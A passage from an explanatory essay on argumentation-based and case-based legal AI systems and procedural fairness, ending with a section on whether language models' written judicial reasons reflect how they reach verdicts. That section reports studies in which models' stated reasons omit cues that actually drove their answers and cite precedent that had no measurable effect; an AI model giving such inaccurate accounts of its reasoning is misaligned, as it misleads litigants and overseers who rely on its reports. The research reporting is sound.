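"Sound" here means only that the argument's premises hold. On the same testimony, the seller wins under two of the standards and loses under the other two, so a statement of reasons that left out the standard would omit the basis for the decision.

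Gordon and colleagues apply the reversed burden to a murder trial. The defendant's witness says that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and the prosecution's witness says that the defendant had time to run away. The defendant has the burden of production, which requires only some evidence of self-defence. The prosecution then has the burden of persuasion and must convince the jury that the killing was not self-defence. If the two witnesses are equally convincing, self-defence succeeds, but it would fail in a civil suit over the same killing, where the defendant has the burden of persuasion.

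Carneades also handles doubt differently from Dung's procedure. In the grounded extension, the deadlock between C and D spreads to B and then to A. In Carneades, a claim either meets its standard or does not, and a claim that fails has no further effect. Some logicians think this is wrong, since an argument that nobody has refuted should still cast doubt on others, like a "zombie" that is neither alive nor fully dead. Gordon and colleagues reply that the burden of proof has already settled the matter. Their view is closer to what courts do, since a judge who cannot tell which witness to believe finds against the party with the burden on that point and moves on to the next point.

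The model still leaves the hardest work to people. It doesn't weigh testimony, and it relies on others, such as a jury, to rank the arguments. Gordon and colleagues do not claim that their standards of proof match the legal ones, and they left "beyond reasonable doubt" to later research.

Assumptions can also put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Courts often accept facts that the other side does not dispute, and Gordon and colleagues cite a Dutch rule that requires them to. Someone without a lawyer may lose a point because she did not realise she could dispute it, so a fair explanation would have to list the assumptions that went against her.

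### PROLEG and the burden of proof

Japanese judges developed the theory of presupposed ultimate facts, which sets out which party must prove which facts and how a judge should decide a civil case when some facts remain uncertain. *Implementing Japanese Presupposed Ultimate Fact Theory in Logic Programming* (Satoh, 2014) describes PROLEG, a programming language from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) that implements this theory.

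PROLEG keeps general rules and exceptions apart. NII's *論理プログラミングに基づく法律表現言語PROLEG* (2022), a poster about the language, gives the example of a seller who claims the price and a buyer who replies that she has already paid. With the defence changed to rescission, a simplified program looks like this:

```
price_due ⇐ contract.
rescinded ⇐ misrepresentation, notice.
affirmed  ⇐ knew_truth, kept_using.

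exception(price_due, rescinded).
exception(rescinded, affirmed).
```

Whoever relies on a conclusion must prove its conditions, and the opponent must prove any exception. The seller therefore has to prove the contract, the buyer has to prove the misrepresentation and her notice, and the seller then has to prove affirmation. A separate list contains the facts the court has found.

Logically, this adds nothing to ordinary Prolog. Satoh shows how to translate a PROLEG rule into a Prolog rule with "not" in front of each exception, read as negation as failure. That reading caused problems with foundlings in the Nationality Act program, but here it matches the legal rule that an unproved fact counts against the party who needed it.

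If the judge cannot choose between the witnesses, she cannot find that the buyer knew the truth, and the program rejects the seller's claim. PROLEG displays its reasoning as a diagram that marks each item as a success (○) or a failure (×) and uses different arrows for conditions and exceptions. Redrawn as a tree, the result is:

```
price due                      ×
├─ contract                    ○
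└─ EXCEPTION: rescinded        ○
   ├─ misrepresentation        ○
   ├─ notice of rescission     ○
   └─ EXCEPTION: affirmed      ×
      ├─ buyer knew the truth  ×
      └─ buyer kept using it   ○
```

Unlike the Nationality Act program, PROLEG also explains why a claim fails. In an example from *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG* (2026), a financial institution wants to keep using a customer's data for marketing after the customer has withdrawn consent, and the diagram ends in a × for the institution. One weakness is that a × beside a fact looks the same whether the judge disbelieved the evidence or found it evenly balanced.

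To test PROLEG, Satoh's team encoded exercises from a textbook on the Japanese theory and found that the program resolved them as legal experts do. This is good evidence that PROLEG applies the theory correctly, but the exercises supply facts that would have to be established at a trial. The NII poster divides a judge's work into finding the facts, fitting them to the legal terms and deriving the judgment. PROLEG only derives the judgment, and the dispute over the press is almost entirely about the facts.

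### What the losing party learns

A program could turn the seller's diagram into a short letter:

> Your claim for the price failed because the buyer had rescinded the contract. You replied that she had already affirmed it. This reply failed because you had to prove that she knew the true age of the press while she went on using it, and the evidence on that point was evenly balanced. Stronger evidence that she knew would have changed the result.

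The first three sentences follow from the diagram and the burden of proof, if the judge has recorded the evidence as balanced. The program produces the last sentence by adding the missing fact and running again, which gives the result that the price is due. The seller learns which of his arguments failed, what defeated it and what he would need on appeal, if the appeal court accepts new evidence. The letter does not include the judge's reasons for finding the two witnesses equally credible. Only she can give them, and a seller who thinks his representative was obviously telling the truth will want them most.

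People who ask for reasons often have a particular alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) addresses such questions using the example of an online shop that the police suspect of fraud. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and a suspicious web address then leads to the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. If the customer withdraws the complaint, it no longer leads to an investigation unless the police already know the owner. An owner who asked why the withdrawal had not cleared him could learn that it had no effect because the police already knew him. He could then dispute that fact or argue that it should not count.

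### Fraud reports to the Dutch police

In September 2019 the Dutch police put an argumentation-based system on their website to help people report online sellers when they had paid for something and never received it. By 2024 people had used it more than 300,000 times, and its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, last changed in November 2025, lists it as in use. Under Dutch law, a missing parcel counts as fraud only if the seller misled the buyer by false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. The old web form often failed to collect the relevant facts.

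The system works as follows:

1. The person describes what happened. The program searches the text for facts, such as whether she paid, and she corrects any mistakes.
2. Using ASPIC+ and the grounded extension, it builds and evaluates arguments about seven possible outcomes, which include accepting the report, consulting a human expert and treating the matter as a civil dispute.
3. It checks whether any further answer could change the result. If so, it asks the most important question that is still relevant.
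4. When no answer could make a difference, it gives its advice and an explanation.

The third step partly protects the right to be heard, because the program does not reach a conclusion while the answer to an unasked question could still change it. However, its questions can cover only the 15 facts that its rules mention. If a case depends on another fact, the program will reach a conclusion too early.

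Odekerken reports that the system's advice agreed with the police analysts' decision in about 85% of submitted reports. The analysts typically decided independently of the advice. Some disagreements arose because the analyst had newer information, for instance that the police had since classified the shop as fraudulent. But the figure excludes people who followed the advice not to report, whom a mistake would hurt most. In a poll shown right after use, people rated the system 4.3 out of 5 on average, but Odekerken does not give a separate score for those it advised against reporting.

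The explanations for a refusal are less automatic than the theory suggests. The team computed the smallest combinations of facts that lead to a refusal, then wrote a text for each by hand. A text might tell a person that this is probably not fraud because she bought from a trusted shop. The program displays the first text that fits her answers, which makes the explanation short and faithful but possibly incomplete. If there were two independent grounds for the refusal, she would see only one and might refute it without changing the result.

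Odekerken also cites an initial experiment in which explanations that gave reasons helped improve people's trust in the system. This is encouraging for the police, but a persuasive explanation can also increase trust in a wrong answer.

The stakes are low because nobody has to follow the system's advice. According to the Algorithm Register, the police process every report whatever the system recommends. They also had TNO, a Dutch research organisation, study whether people could understand and use the system, and followed TNO's recommendations on language and design.

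The police have other argumentation-based tools at various stages of development. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes one that helps officers choose among more than 600 types of crime. Another classifies online shops, and its consequences are more serious because the police have fraudulent shops taken offline. It combines rules with comparisons to earlier shops, and a human analyst checks each recommendation. In Odekerken's example, the program reports that a shop seems honest, but that the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can check by making a payment. A losing party needs this sort of explanation, but Odekerken discusses its value for analysts, the public and the company that registers web addresses, and does not mention the shop's owner.

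### Is argumentation the best fit for law?

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, compare explanations that use examples, rules and arguments, and conclude that arguments suit law best. Their main reason is that courts hear both sides, and an argumentation-based system lets a party add a counterargument and see whether the result changes. They overstate the case when they say that nobody can challenge an explanation by example or by rule, since anyone who doubts Clara's citizenship can challenge a line of her proof tree. The advantage of arguments is that the explanation includes the losing side's case and shows where it failed.

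Prajescu and Confalonieri accept that such explanations are complex, but reply that law is complex too. They add that a program can give a judge the full version and a layperson a simpler one. Computing time is seldom the main difficulty. Odekerken and several co-authors proved that finding the grounded extension in ASPIC+ is manageable under one common way of ranking arguments but NP-hard under another, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. The police system has only 43 rules and takes less than two milliseconds on average to check whether further answers matter.

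Understanding the result is harder, even for specialists. In one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples, a publisher sues a blogger who posted extracts from its new book. As they summarise Italian law, he may do this if he names the author and title and uses the extracts for criticism or discussion. They model these conditions as two separate attacks on the publisher's claim. The publisher answers the attack about criticism by saying that the extracts gave away the plot, but the attack about naming the author and title goes unanswered. They still declare the publisher's claim successful, although under Dung's definitions it cannot succeed without a defence against both attacks. The blogger's opposing claim fails as well, so on their graph neither side establishes its case.

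The mistake comes from the modelling. Naming the author satisfies only one of the exception's two conditions, so both belong in one argument, which the publisher can defeat by refuting either condition. With that correction, the publisher wins. The graph is open enough for a reader to find the error, but a blogger without a lawyer would probably not have found it.

People have to build these arguments by hand. The police found it fairly straightforward to identify the rules for fraud, but difficult to work out the counterarguments. For example, they normally want a buyer to wait five days after the promised delivery date before reporting fraud. When the team added attempted fraud, in which the buyer notices the deception and never pays, the experts struggled to say whether too short a wait should defeat that kind of report too. If the rule-makers attach an objection to the wrong step, the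 program will reject good claims and still give clear reasons for rejecting them.

Preferences between values are the most serious problem for procedural fairness. In another of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples, a customer wants his bank to refund a payment he says he never authorised. Each argument promotes a value, such as customer protection or fairness, and an attack fails if the court ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Prajescu and Confalonieri rank customer protection first, and the customer wins. If fairness comes first and the rest of the order stays the same, the bank wins on the same arguments. They find it interesting that the ranking reveals the favoured party before anyone has considered all the arguments. A litigant could reasonably see this as a sign that the court had prejudged the case. Both parties should at least know the ranking and be able to challenge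 it before the decision.

Prajescu and Confalonieri call for empirical studies of how legal professionals and laypeople use these systems, but offer none themselves. The Dutch results show that the public can use an argumentation-based system on a large scale and that most users seem to like it. The results do not show whether someone who was refused could identify the fact to dispute, or whether disputing it ever changed the outcome.

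## How does a program argue from earlier cases?

An argumentation-based system needs a ranking of which arguments outweigh others, and courts often take that ranking from earlier decisions. Similar cases should have similar outcomes, and in common-law countries the precedents of higher courts bind later judges. A party who loses because of a precedent needs to know which case it was and why it applies to her.

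The hard part for a program is recognising a like case. Bench-Capon recalls in *HYPO'S Legacy* that courts have treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because all of them were dangerous without looking it. Comparing their everyday features would never have grouped them together.

### HYPO's three moves

In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that compares cases in American trade secret law. Under this law, a company can sue a rival for misappropriating valuable information, such as a recipe or a design, that the company took reasonable steps to keep secret. HYPO has 33 cases and compares cases only on 13 "dimensions", each a legally relevant aspect of a case. The dimension for security measures, for example, has eight points, from minimal precautions to non-disclosure agreements with employees.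 Stronger measures favor the plaintiff, the company that sues.

Bench-Capon illustrates the method with *USM v. Marson*, a dispute about the manufacture of blind rivets:

1. The plaintiff cites the most similar precedent that a plaintiff won. This is *Space Aero v. Darling*, which shares three dimensions with the new case.
2. The defendant distinguishes the precedent, because USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. It also cites two counterexamples, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, which defendants won.
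3. The plaintiff rebuts. It can distinguish the counterexamples, emphasise points on which its own case is stronger, or cite a case that a plaintiff won despite equally wide disclosure.

HYPO ranks one precedent above another only if the first shares with the new case every dimension that the second shares, and at least one more. A precedent that shares more dimensions therefore does not always rank higher. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with *USM* and *Automated Systems* shares only two, but at least one of those two is not among the three, so the defendant can use *Automated Systems* as a counterexample.

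HYPO leaves the decision to the user. Its output can therefore show a losing party her best arguments, but not why the judge preferred the other side's.

### Factors in CATO

In the 1990s Vincent Aleven, working with Ashley, built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, 13 for each side, and its collection grew to 148 cases. A factor is either present or absent, and it always favours the same side. Each factor has a simple rationale. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) gives the rationale for disclosure in negotiations as "Plaintiff gave his property away."

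To distinguish a precedent that a plaintiff won, a defendant needs a difference that makes the new plaintiff's case weaker. This can be either a factor in his favor that the precedent lacked or a factor in the earlier plaintiff's favor that the new case lacks. Pointing out a difference that makes the new plaintiff's case stronger only helps her.

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, discusses an example with two precedents and a new case, which he calls *Bribed*:

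| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | security measures, deception | disclosure to outsiders, information available elsewhere | plaintiff |
| *NoMeasures* | bribed employee | disclosure to outsiders, information available elsewhere | defendant |
| *Bribed* | security measures, bribed employee | disclosure to outsiders, product can be reverse-engineered | undecided |

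The plaintiff in *Bribed* cites *Deceived*, and the defendant objects that he deceived nobody. CATO can downplay this distinction because its factor hierarchy puts both deception and bribery under "questionable means", so one can substitute for the other. The defendant also objects that anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart. The plaintiff replies that *Deceived* had much the same weakness, since the information in that case was available elsewhere. *NoMeasures* does not help the defendant either, because the plaintiff in that case had no security measures.

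A later model of this dialogue does not use the hierarchy and produces every rebuttal its definitions allow. One such rebuttal is that the availability of the information in *Deceived* cancels out the deception. Bench-Capon objects that availability and deception concern quite different questions, and that a reader cannot tell which rebuttal decided the case, a serious defect in a statement of reasons.

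### When a precedent forces the result

HYPO and CATO generate arguments from precedents but do not determine whether the court is free to depart from them. The philosopher John Horty proposed two definitions of when a precedent binds a court, called the reason model and the result model.

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a precedent as a triple (s, X, x), where s is the set of factors present in the case, X is the reason, a set of factors from s that all favour the winner, and x is the outcome. By deciding the case, the court ranks X above all the factors in s that favour the loser, and a later court may not contradict that ranking. In the reason model, X contains the factors the court said it relied on, while in the result model it contains all the factors that favour the winner.

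Suppose a plaintiff had security measures (M) and the defendant bribed one of its employees (B), but the plaintiff had disclosed the information in negotiations (D). The plaintiff won, and the court gave the security measures as its reason. With "<" for "is weaker than", the precedent establishes:

```
Reason model:   {D} < {M}
Result model:   {D} < {M, B}
```

A new case has security measures and disclosure but no bribe. In a variant of it, the product can also be reverse-engineered (R), which favours the defendant. To see whether the precedent forces a plaintiff win, one works out what a defendant win would imply:

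| Factors in the new case | A defendant win implies | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D | {M} < {D} | plaintiff must win | court is free |
| M, D, R | {M} < {D, R} | court is free | court is free |

In the first row, a decision for the defendant would contradict the reason model's ranking. It would be consistent with the result model's ranking, because disclosure might outweigh security measures alone but not security measures and a bribe together. The result model forces an outcome only by *a fortiori* reasoning, when every difference between the cases makes the new one at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. In the second row, the defendant has a factor that no court has yet weighed, so neither model decides the case.

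Even then, under the reason model, the court may not give the disclosure as its only reason for finding for the defendant, since that would rank M below D. It may rely on the reverse engineering, alone or together with the disclosure. Its choice also affects later cases because, as *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) points out, judges who lack a precedent have to express a preference, which then governs those cases.

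Under the result model, a lawyer can easily avoid following a precedent, because 26 factors allow about 67 million combinations and the lawyer can nearly always find some difference between the cases. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a case about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, the plaintiff had taken security measures and had a unique product, and he won although others could easily copy the recipe. The passage of the judgment on copying does not mention uniqueness, so Bench-Capon reads it as a ruling that security measures alone outweigh ease of copying. The plaintiff in *Bribed* could use that ruling, but under the result model the defendant could answer that the *Bribed* plaintiff's product was not unique.

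The reason model is fairer to someone relying on a precedent, because it holds later courts to what the earlier court wrote. But it gives great weight to how a judge phrases her reasons. If a program drafted those reasons, its choice of which factors to mention could affect people who were never parties to the case.

Both models produce wrong results when they treat a case as a single contest. In the first new case above, the reason model requires a decision for the plaintiff although nothing suggests that the defendant did anything improper. Even when careful security shows that information was secret, it cannot show that anyone misappropriated it.

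### Dividing a case into issues

The remedy is to apply precedents to one issue at a time. American trade secret law has roughly this structure:

```
Defendant misappropriated a trade secret
├─ the information is a trade secret
│  ├─ it is valuable
│  └─ AND the plaintiff maintained its secrecy
└─ AND the defendant misappropriated it
   ├─ by improper means
   └─ OR by using it in breach of confidence
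```

The precedent about the bribe now establishes only that security measures outweigh disclosure on the question of secrecy. The plaintiff in the new case wins that point but still has to prove misappropriation.

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley used this structure in 2003 for Issue-Based Prediction (IBP). The program applies strict logic at the top of the tree and compares factors and precedents to decide the individual issues below. It also gives special treatment to "knock-out" factors, which almost always settle a case. For example, a plaintiff practically never wins if competitors already know the information.

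*Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2015) reproduces the results. On 186 cases, 148 of them from CATO's collection, IBP was right in 170 (91.4%), was wrong in 15 and made no prediction in one. The best purely statistical method, Naive Bayes, reached 86.5%, a version of CATO 77.8% and a version of HYPO 68.3%. HYPO scored low mainly because it made no prediction in 50 cases. It was wrong in only nine, so when it did predict, it was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than IBP. A program that leaves doubtful cases to the judge is safer for a litigant than one that guesses.

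Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues rebuilt CATO with the approach that became known as ANGELIC. It arranges a field of law as a tree, with the verdict at the top, then the issues, then increasingly specific factors. Later versions add questions for the user at the bottom. The tree is a generalisation of Dung's frameworks in which each node has its own test, and the test depends only on the nodes directly below it. For instance, the program decides whether the defendant used the information with these rules, in this order:

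```
accept if the two products are identical
accept if the information gave the defendant a competitive advantage
accept if an employee brought the plaintiff's tools along
reject if the defendant generated the information independently
accept
```

The first rule that fits decides the point, so evidence of independent work cannot help a defendant whose product is identical. The last rule assumes by default that the defendant used the information. The programmers chose this default because judgments seldom discussed the point, presumably because nobody disputed it. When the default applies, the printed explanation reads "accepted that the information was used" instead of "the information was used". This difference helps a defendant, because it identifies a point that the program decided against them without any evidence.

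The first version decided 25 of 32 cases (78%) correctly. It got all ten defendant wins right but seven of the 22 plaintiff wins wrong, so every error hurt the plaintiff, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. Five of the seven errors, including *Mason*, involved a product that could be reverse-engineered, and the tree included no way for the plaintiff to answer that point. However, the programmers could trace six of the seven errors to one branch of the tree and read the judgments to see what it lacked.

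### A tree for human rights cases

In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) used ANGELIC to build a program that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a breach of Article 6. They built the tree from the court's own guides with advice from a legal expert, not from a collection of past cases. The tree has five issues: whether the applicant is a victim, whether the application is admissible, whether the proceedings were fair and public, whether the national court presumed the applicant innocent, and whether it respected the minimum rights of the defence. Below these are 35 yes-or-no questions. The program prints a line of explanation for each node it evaluates, and ends with the verdict.

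The researchers first ran the program on ten cases from an earlier study, and it got all of them right. They then selected 30 cases, half of them violations, read each judgment and entered the answers by hand. The program got 29 right. They report an overall accuracy of 97% on 40 cases, though one case, *Khanustaranov v. Russia*, is in both sets.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. "No violation" is the program's default, so the 15 cases without a violation were an easy test. The questions also leave much of the legal work to the person who answers them. Lawyers can disagree at length about whether there was "equality of arms", which means a fair chance for each side to present its case, but once someone answers no, the tree simply outputs a violation. In the test, the answers came from judgments in which the court had already explained its decision. Collenette and colleagues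 criticise machine-learning studies for taking their facts from such judgments, but the objection applies at least as strongly to their own test. They compare their result with the 84% that an earlier statistical model achieved on Article 6 cases, but that model worked directly from the text, without a person to answer questions.

The program's only error was in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, where one wrong answer, about delays by the government, was enough to make it miss a violation. The explanation made the wrong answer easy to find. The researchers attributed the mistake to the difficulty of the case, but the wording of the question probably contributed. The question as printed is "Did the government cause any unreasonable delays?", and the program treats a yes as meaning that the government did not.

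The team also built a website that advises people on whether their application is admissible. The court rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible. A full explanation would overwhelm most applicants, so the website starts from the answer that made the application inadmissible and prints only the branch above it. Three lawyers tried a first version and 14 tried a later one, and most found it useful and its explanations adequate. One asked for references to the court's key cases, which applicants would also need to contest the advice. The surveys measured the lawyers' opinions, and the researchers did not report how often the advice was right.

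### Who decides that a factor is present?

HYPO used the facts to place a case on each dimension, so the parties could argue about degree. In CATO, an analyst reads the facts and decides which factors are present before the program starts. Bench-Capon notes that the parties can then no longer argue about the point at which an aspect of the case begins to favour one side.

Courts often have to decide whether a description such as "can be reverse-engineered" fits the facts. In *Technicon v. Curtis 1000*, over 2,000 hours of work on copying a system had not produced a fully functional product, and the court held that the secret was not readily ascertainable. An analyst who had simply recorded that description would have decided the dispute for the court.

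Experts do not always draw these lines in the same place. In his history of HYPO, Bench-Capon equates CATO's "security measures" factor with anything above the minimum on HYPO's scale. In 2021 he suggested instead that middling measures favour neither side. The 2015 study he co-wrote lists seven factors for *Boeing v. Sierracin*, a case about the design of cockpit windows. His 2021 article lists six, only four of which are the same. It drops the defendant's agreement not to disclose the information, although it mentions more than 270 contracts with a confidentiality clause. Bench-Capon warns that his 2021 analysis is only an illustration. Boeing wins on either list, but such differences could change the outcome of a closer case.

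Procedural fairness therefore requires that the parties see the list of factors and can dispute it before the program runs. Many litigants would want to object to a finding such as "security measures were present", but an explanation that begins with that finding takes it as given. Automating the identification of factors does not remove the problem, because models trained on people's annotations inherit the annotators' judgments. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, had people annotate human rights cases to train models for this task.

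### Bias in the case base

A program that follows precedents also follows the unjust ones. Bench-Capon accepts that any collection of precedents probably contains biased or incorrect decisions. The models of precedent can detect some of them. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and another loses, even though the second has more factors on her side and fewer against her. The two decisions are inconsistent under the result model, and they support opposite outcomes in a third case. A program can report the conflict, and a lawyer can ask why the stronger plaintiff lost.

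This works for isolated injustices but not for systematic ones. Suppose judges had long believed large companies about their security measures and doubted small ones. The analyst, working from the judgments, would record security measures as a factor for the large companies but not for the small ones. The case base would be consistent, and it would not record company size. If a small company lost, the program would explain clearly, citing precedents, that the company had failed to protect its secrets.

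The choice of cases matters too. Collenette and colleagues note that British law reports publish less than 2% of judgments, mostly from the highest courts. This selection favours authoritative decisions but provides little information about how lower courts treat ordinary litigants.

Old cases can also mislead because the law has changed. JURI Says, a program that learned from past judgments to predict new ones at the European Court of Human Rights, was right in 87.2% of cases in January 2021 and in 48.9% that November. Collenette and colleagues argue that a tree is easier to keep up to date, since a change in the law affects only a few nodes, but someone has to update them. Their own admissibility tree still gave applicants six months to apply to the court after the limit became four months in February 2022.

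### Right outcomes for wrong reasons

High accuracy does not show that a program decides for the right reasons. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) demonstrated this in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* using neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. They generated artificial decisions from known rules, so they could check which of the rules the networks had learned.

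One set of decisions concerned an imaginary benefit with six conditions, for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. For example, women had to be at least 60 and men at least 65, and the claimant had to live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, but at least 50 miles away if the spouse was an out-patient. After training on 2,400 decisions, the networks decided about 99% of similar cases correctly.

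The researchers then wrote test cases that met all the conditions except possibly one. The networks were right in 50 to 53% of cases when the outcome depended only on age and sex, and in 50%, no better than chance, when it depended only on distance. They did poorly because the rejected claimants in the training data failed about four conditions on average, so a program could identify almost all of them while ignoring two of the six conditions.

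The results for real law were similar. Under the Dutch civil code, a person who commits a wrongful act must repair the damage only if the act can be imputed to her, which roughly means that she is answerable for it. Networks trained on 500 examples decided 98 to 99% of ordinary test cases correctly. But when imputability was the only condition missing, the most complex network wrongly held the person liable in 87.5% of cases.

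Steging and colleagues turn this into a general test. The evaluator first measures the program's ordinary accuracy. If it is high enough, experts write cases that isolate one legal condition at a time, and the evaluator examines how the program decides them. The results can also guide further training. After training on 50,000 examples in which every rejected claimant failed exactly one condition, the simplest network scored 98.5% on age and sex and 97.2% on distance. The method needs experts who agree on the right answers, so it suits settled rules better than contested ones.

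A program's reasons are harder to check after the fact when the program works from real judgments. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), lawyers assessed the passages that software had extracted to explain predictions about human rights cases. They considered whether the passages supported the outcome and were sufficient for it, and they disagreed with the extraction techniques.

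Anyone can read the rules in an explicit tree, but a test of overall accuracy can still miss mistakes in them. Article 6 allows a court to exclude the public from a hearing, for example to protect a child, but still requires it to pronounce judgment publicly. As printed, Collenette and colleagues' tree accepts a closed hearing only if the judgment was also secret, so it would report a breach when a court did what the article requires. Their 40 test cases did not reveal this error, but a single case written to isolate that condition would have.

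## Do a language model's written reasons show how it reached its result?

Steging and colleagues' networks produced only verdicts, so the researchers had to work out from test cases what the networks had learned. A language model also writes out its reasons, usually in good legal prose, but a neutral tone is not evidence of how the model reached its result. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) concedes that "It sounds like a judge," but argues that judging takes more than sounding like one. Coan and Surden (2025) connect the seeming neutrality of such text to legal formalists' old hope that law might one day do without the subjectivity of judges.

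### How a model writes a verdict and its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the preceding text to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next, then selects one. It produces both the verdict and the reasons this way, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the reasons caused the verdict.

If a language model writes its verdict before its reasons, the reasons cannot have caused the verdict, because the model had not written them yet. The model is continuing a text that already contains the verdict, and the natural continuation is an argument for it. Reasons written first can influence the verdict, because the model calculates the verdict from the text that precedes it. But that text also includes the facts of the case, which may determine the verdict regardless of the reasons.

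Reasoning models write out lengthy working before they answer, but the parties usually see only the judgment, which may omit the consideration that decided the outcome.

Omissions of this kind are well documented outside law. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found models often relied on hidden cues in a question without mentioning them in their reasoning, and that Chen and colleagues found newer reasoning models seldom mentioned a hint even when it had clearly influenced the answer. Training can also teach a model to leave out what determined its answer. *JPO* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict criminal judgments from explanations written by a second model. The second model was given the correct judgment along with each case, and in early experiments it argued backwards from that judgment.

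### Changing one fact at a time

Since nobody can read the cause of a verdict off the page, researchers change the case and observe what happens.

Suppose a statute requires a landlord to return a tenant's deposit unless he sends her an itemised list of damage within 30 days after she moves out. Ana, a nurse, moves out and leaves a broken door. The landlord keeps the deposit and sends his list on day 41. A language model drafts a judgment in Ana's favour and gives the late list as the reason.

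A tester now changes the date and nothing else. Then she restores the date and changes Ana's occupation, which should not matter. Four of the possible outcomes are:

| Change | New result | New reasons | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List sent on day 21 | landlord wins | the list was in time | the date mattered, as the first judgment stated |
| List sent on day 21 | Ana wins | the list was too vague | the date may not have decided the first case |
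| Ana is a gambler | Ana wins | the list was late | her occupation made no difference here |
| Ana is a gambler | landlord wins | the lateness was trivial | her occupation mattered, and the reasons conceal it |

The second outcome is ambiguous. The list may have been both late and vague, with either defect enough to produce the same result, and the tester would have to correct both to find out. She also has to run every version many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Even a perfect score covers only the facts she thought to change.

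*JPO* used the first kind of change on a larger scale. Legal collaborators edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 criminal cases and checked whether the model changed the statutory article, charge or sentence in the direction the law requires.

### Precedent against sympathy

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026, first circulated in January 2025) used changes of both kinds to compare a language model with judges. It reused an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal modelled on a real war crimes case. The defendant, a senior officer, had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversal. Some read about a remorseful defendant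 who later worked for reconciliation, and others about an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination, and asked for a decision and a paragraph of reasons. The shares of decisions upholding the conviction, calculated from the differences they report, were:

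| | Precedent for conviction | Precedent for reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |

The judges responded to the defendant's character, while GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent. The judges' odd tendency to convict more often against the precedent is probably due to chance in a small sample. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. The precedent was not strictly binding, but their description is still generous, because GPT-4o upheld three quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal.

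None of the judges, students or GPT-4o runs mentioned sympathy in their reasons. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its reasons, while the judges did so in 61% of theirs.

The attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge are more informative about its reasons than the main experiment. In one, the prompt explained that real judges are influenced by sympathy and told the model to take it into account. The defendant's character still had no significant effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared as well. Yet 89% of the reasons still cited precedent. Finding no significant effect in 100 runs does not prove that precedent had no influence, but a party reading those reasons would have greatly overestimated how much it mattered.

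In another attempt, GPT-4o had to apply five judicial philosophies to the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent that favored conviction. It upheld the conviction every time and changed only the argument. When applying legal realism, which considers consequences as well as rules, it argued that the existing rule was good policy.

A third prompt asked the model to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar. With this prompt, the defendant's character did affect the result, but the model's reasons did not mention it. Posner and Saran present this effect as a step towards human behaviour, but by their own description the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

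Newer models that could take in the whole file showed an effect of sympathy in four of eight series of runs, and in one of those four the effect was reversed. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the effect at one randomness setting but not at another. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o overlooked the cues because they had to shorten the longest documents for it, but they also state that the cues were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Because results varied between models, a court that had tested one model for this bias would have to test its replacement too.

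### More rule-following or better judging?

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary dispute, in which a woman injured in a car accident has suffered $750,000 in non-economic losses, such as pain. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. In half the versions of the case, the court sits in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, it sits in South Dakota, which has a looser standard of applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran took that to be the state where both parties lived.

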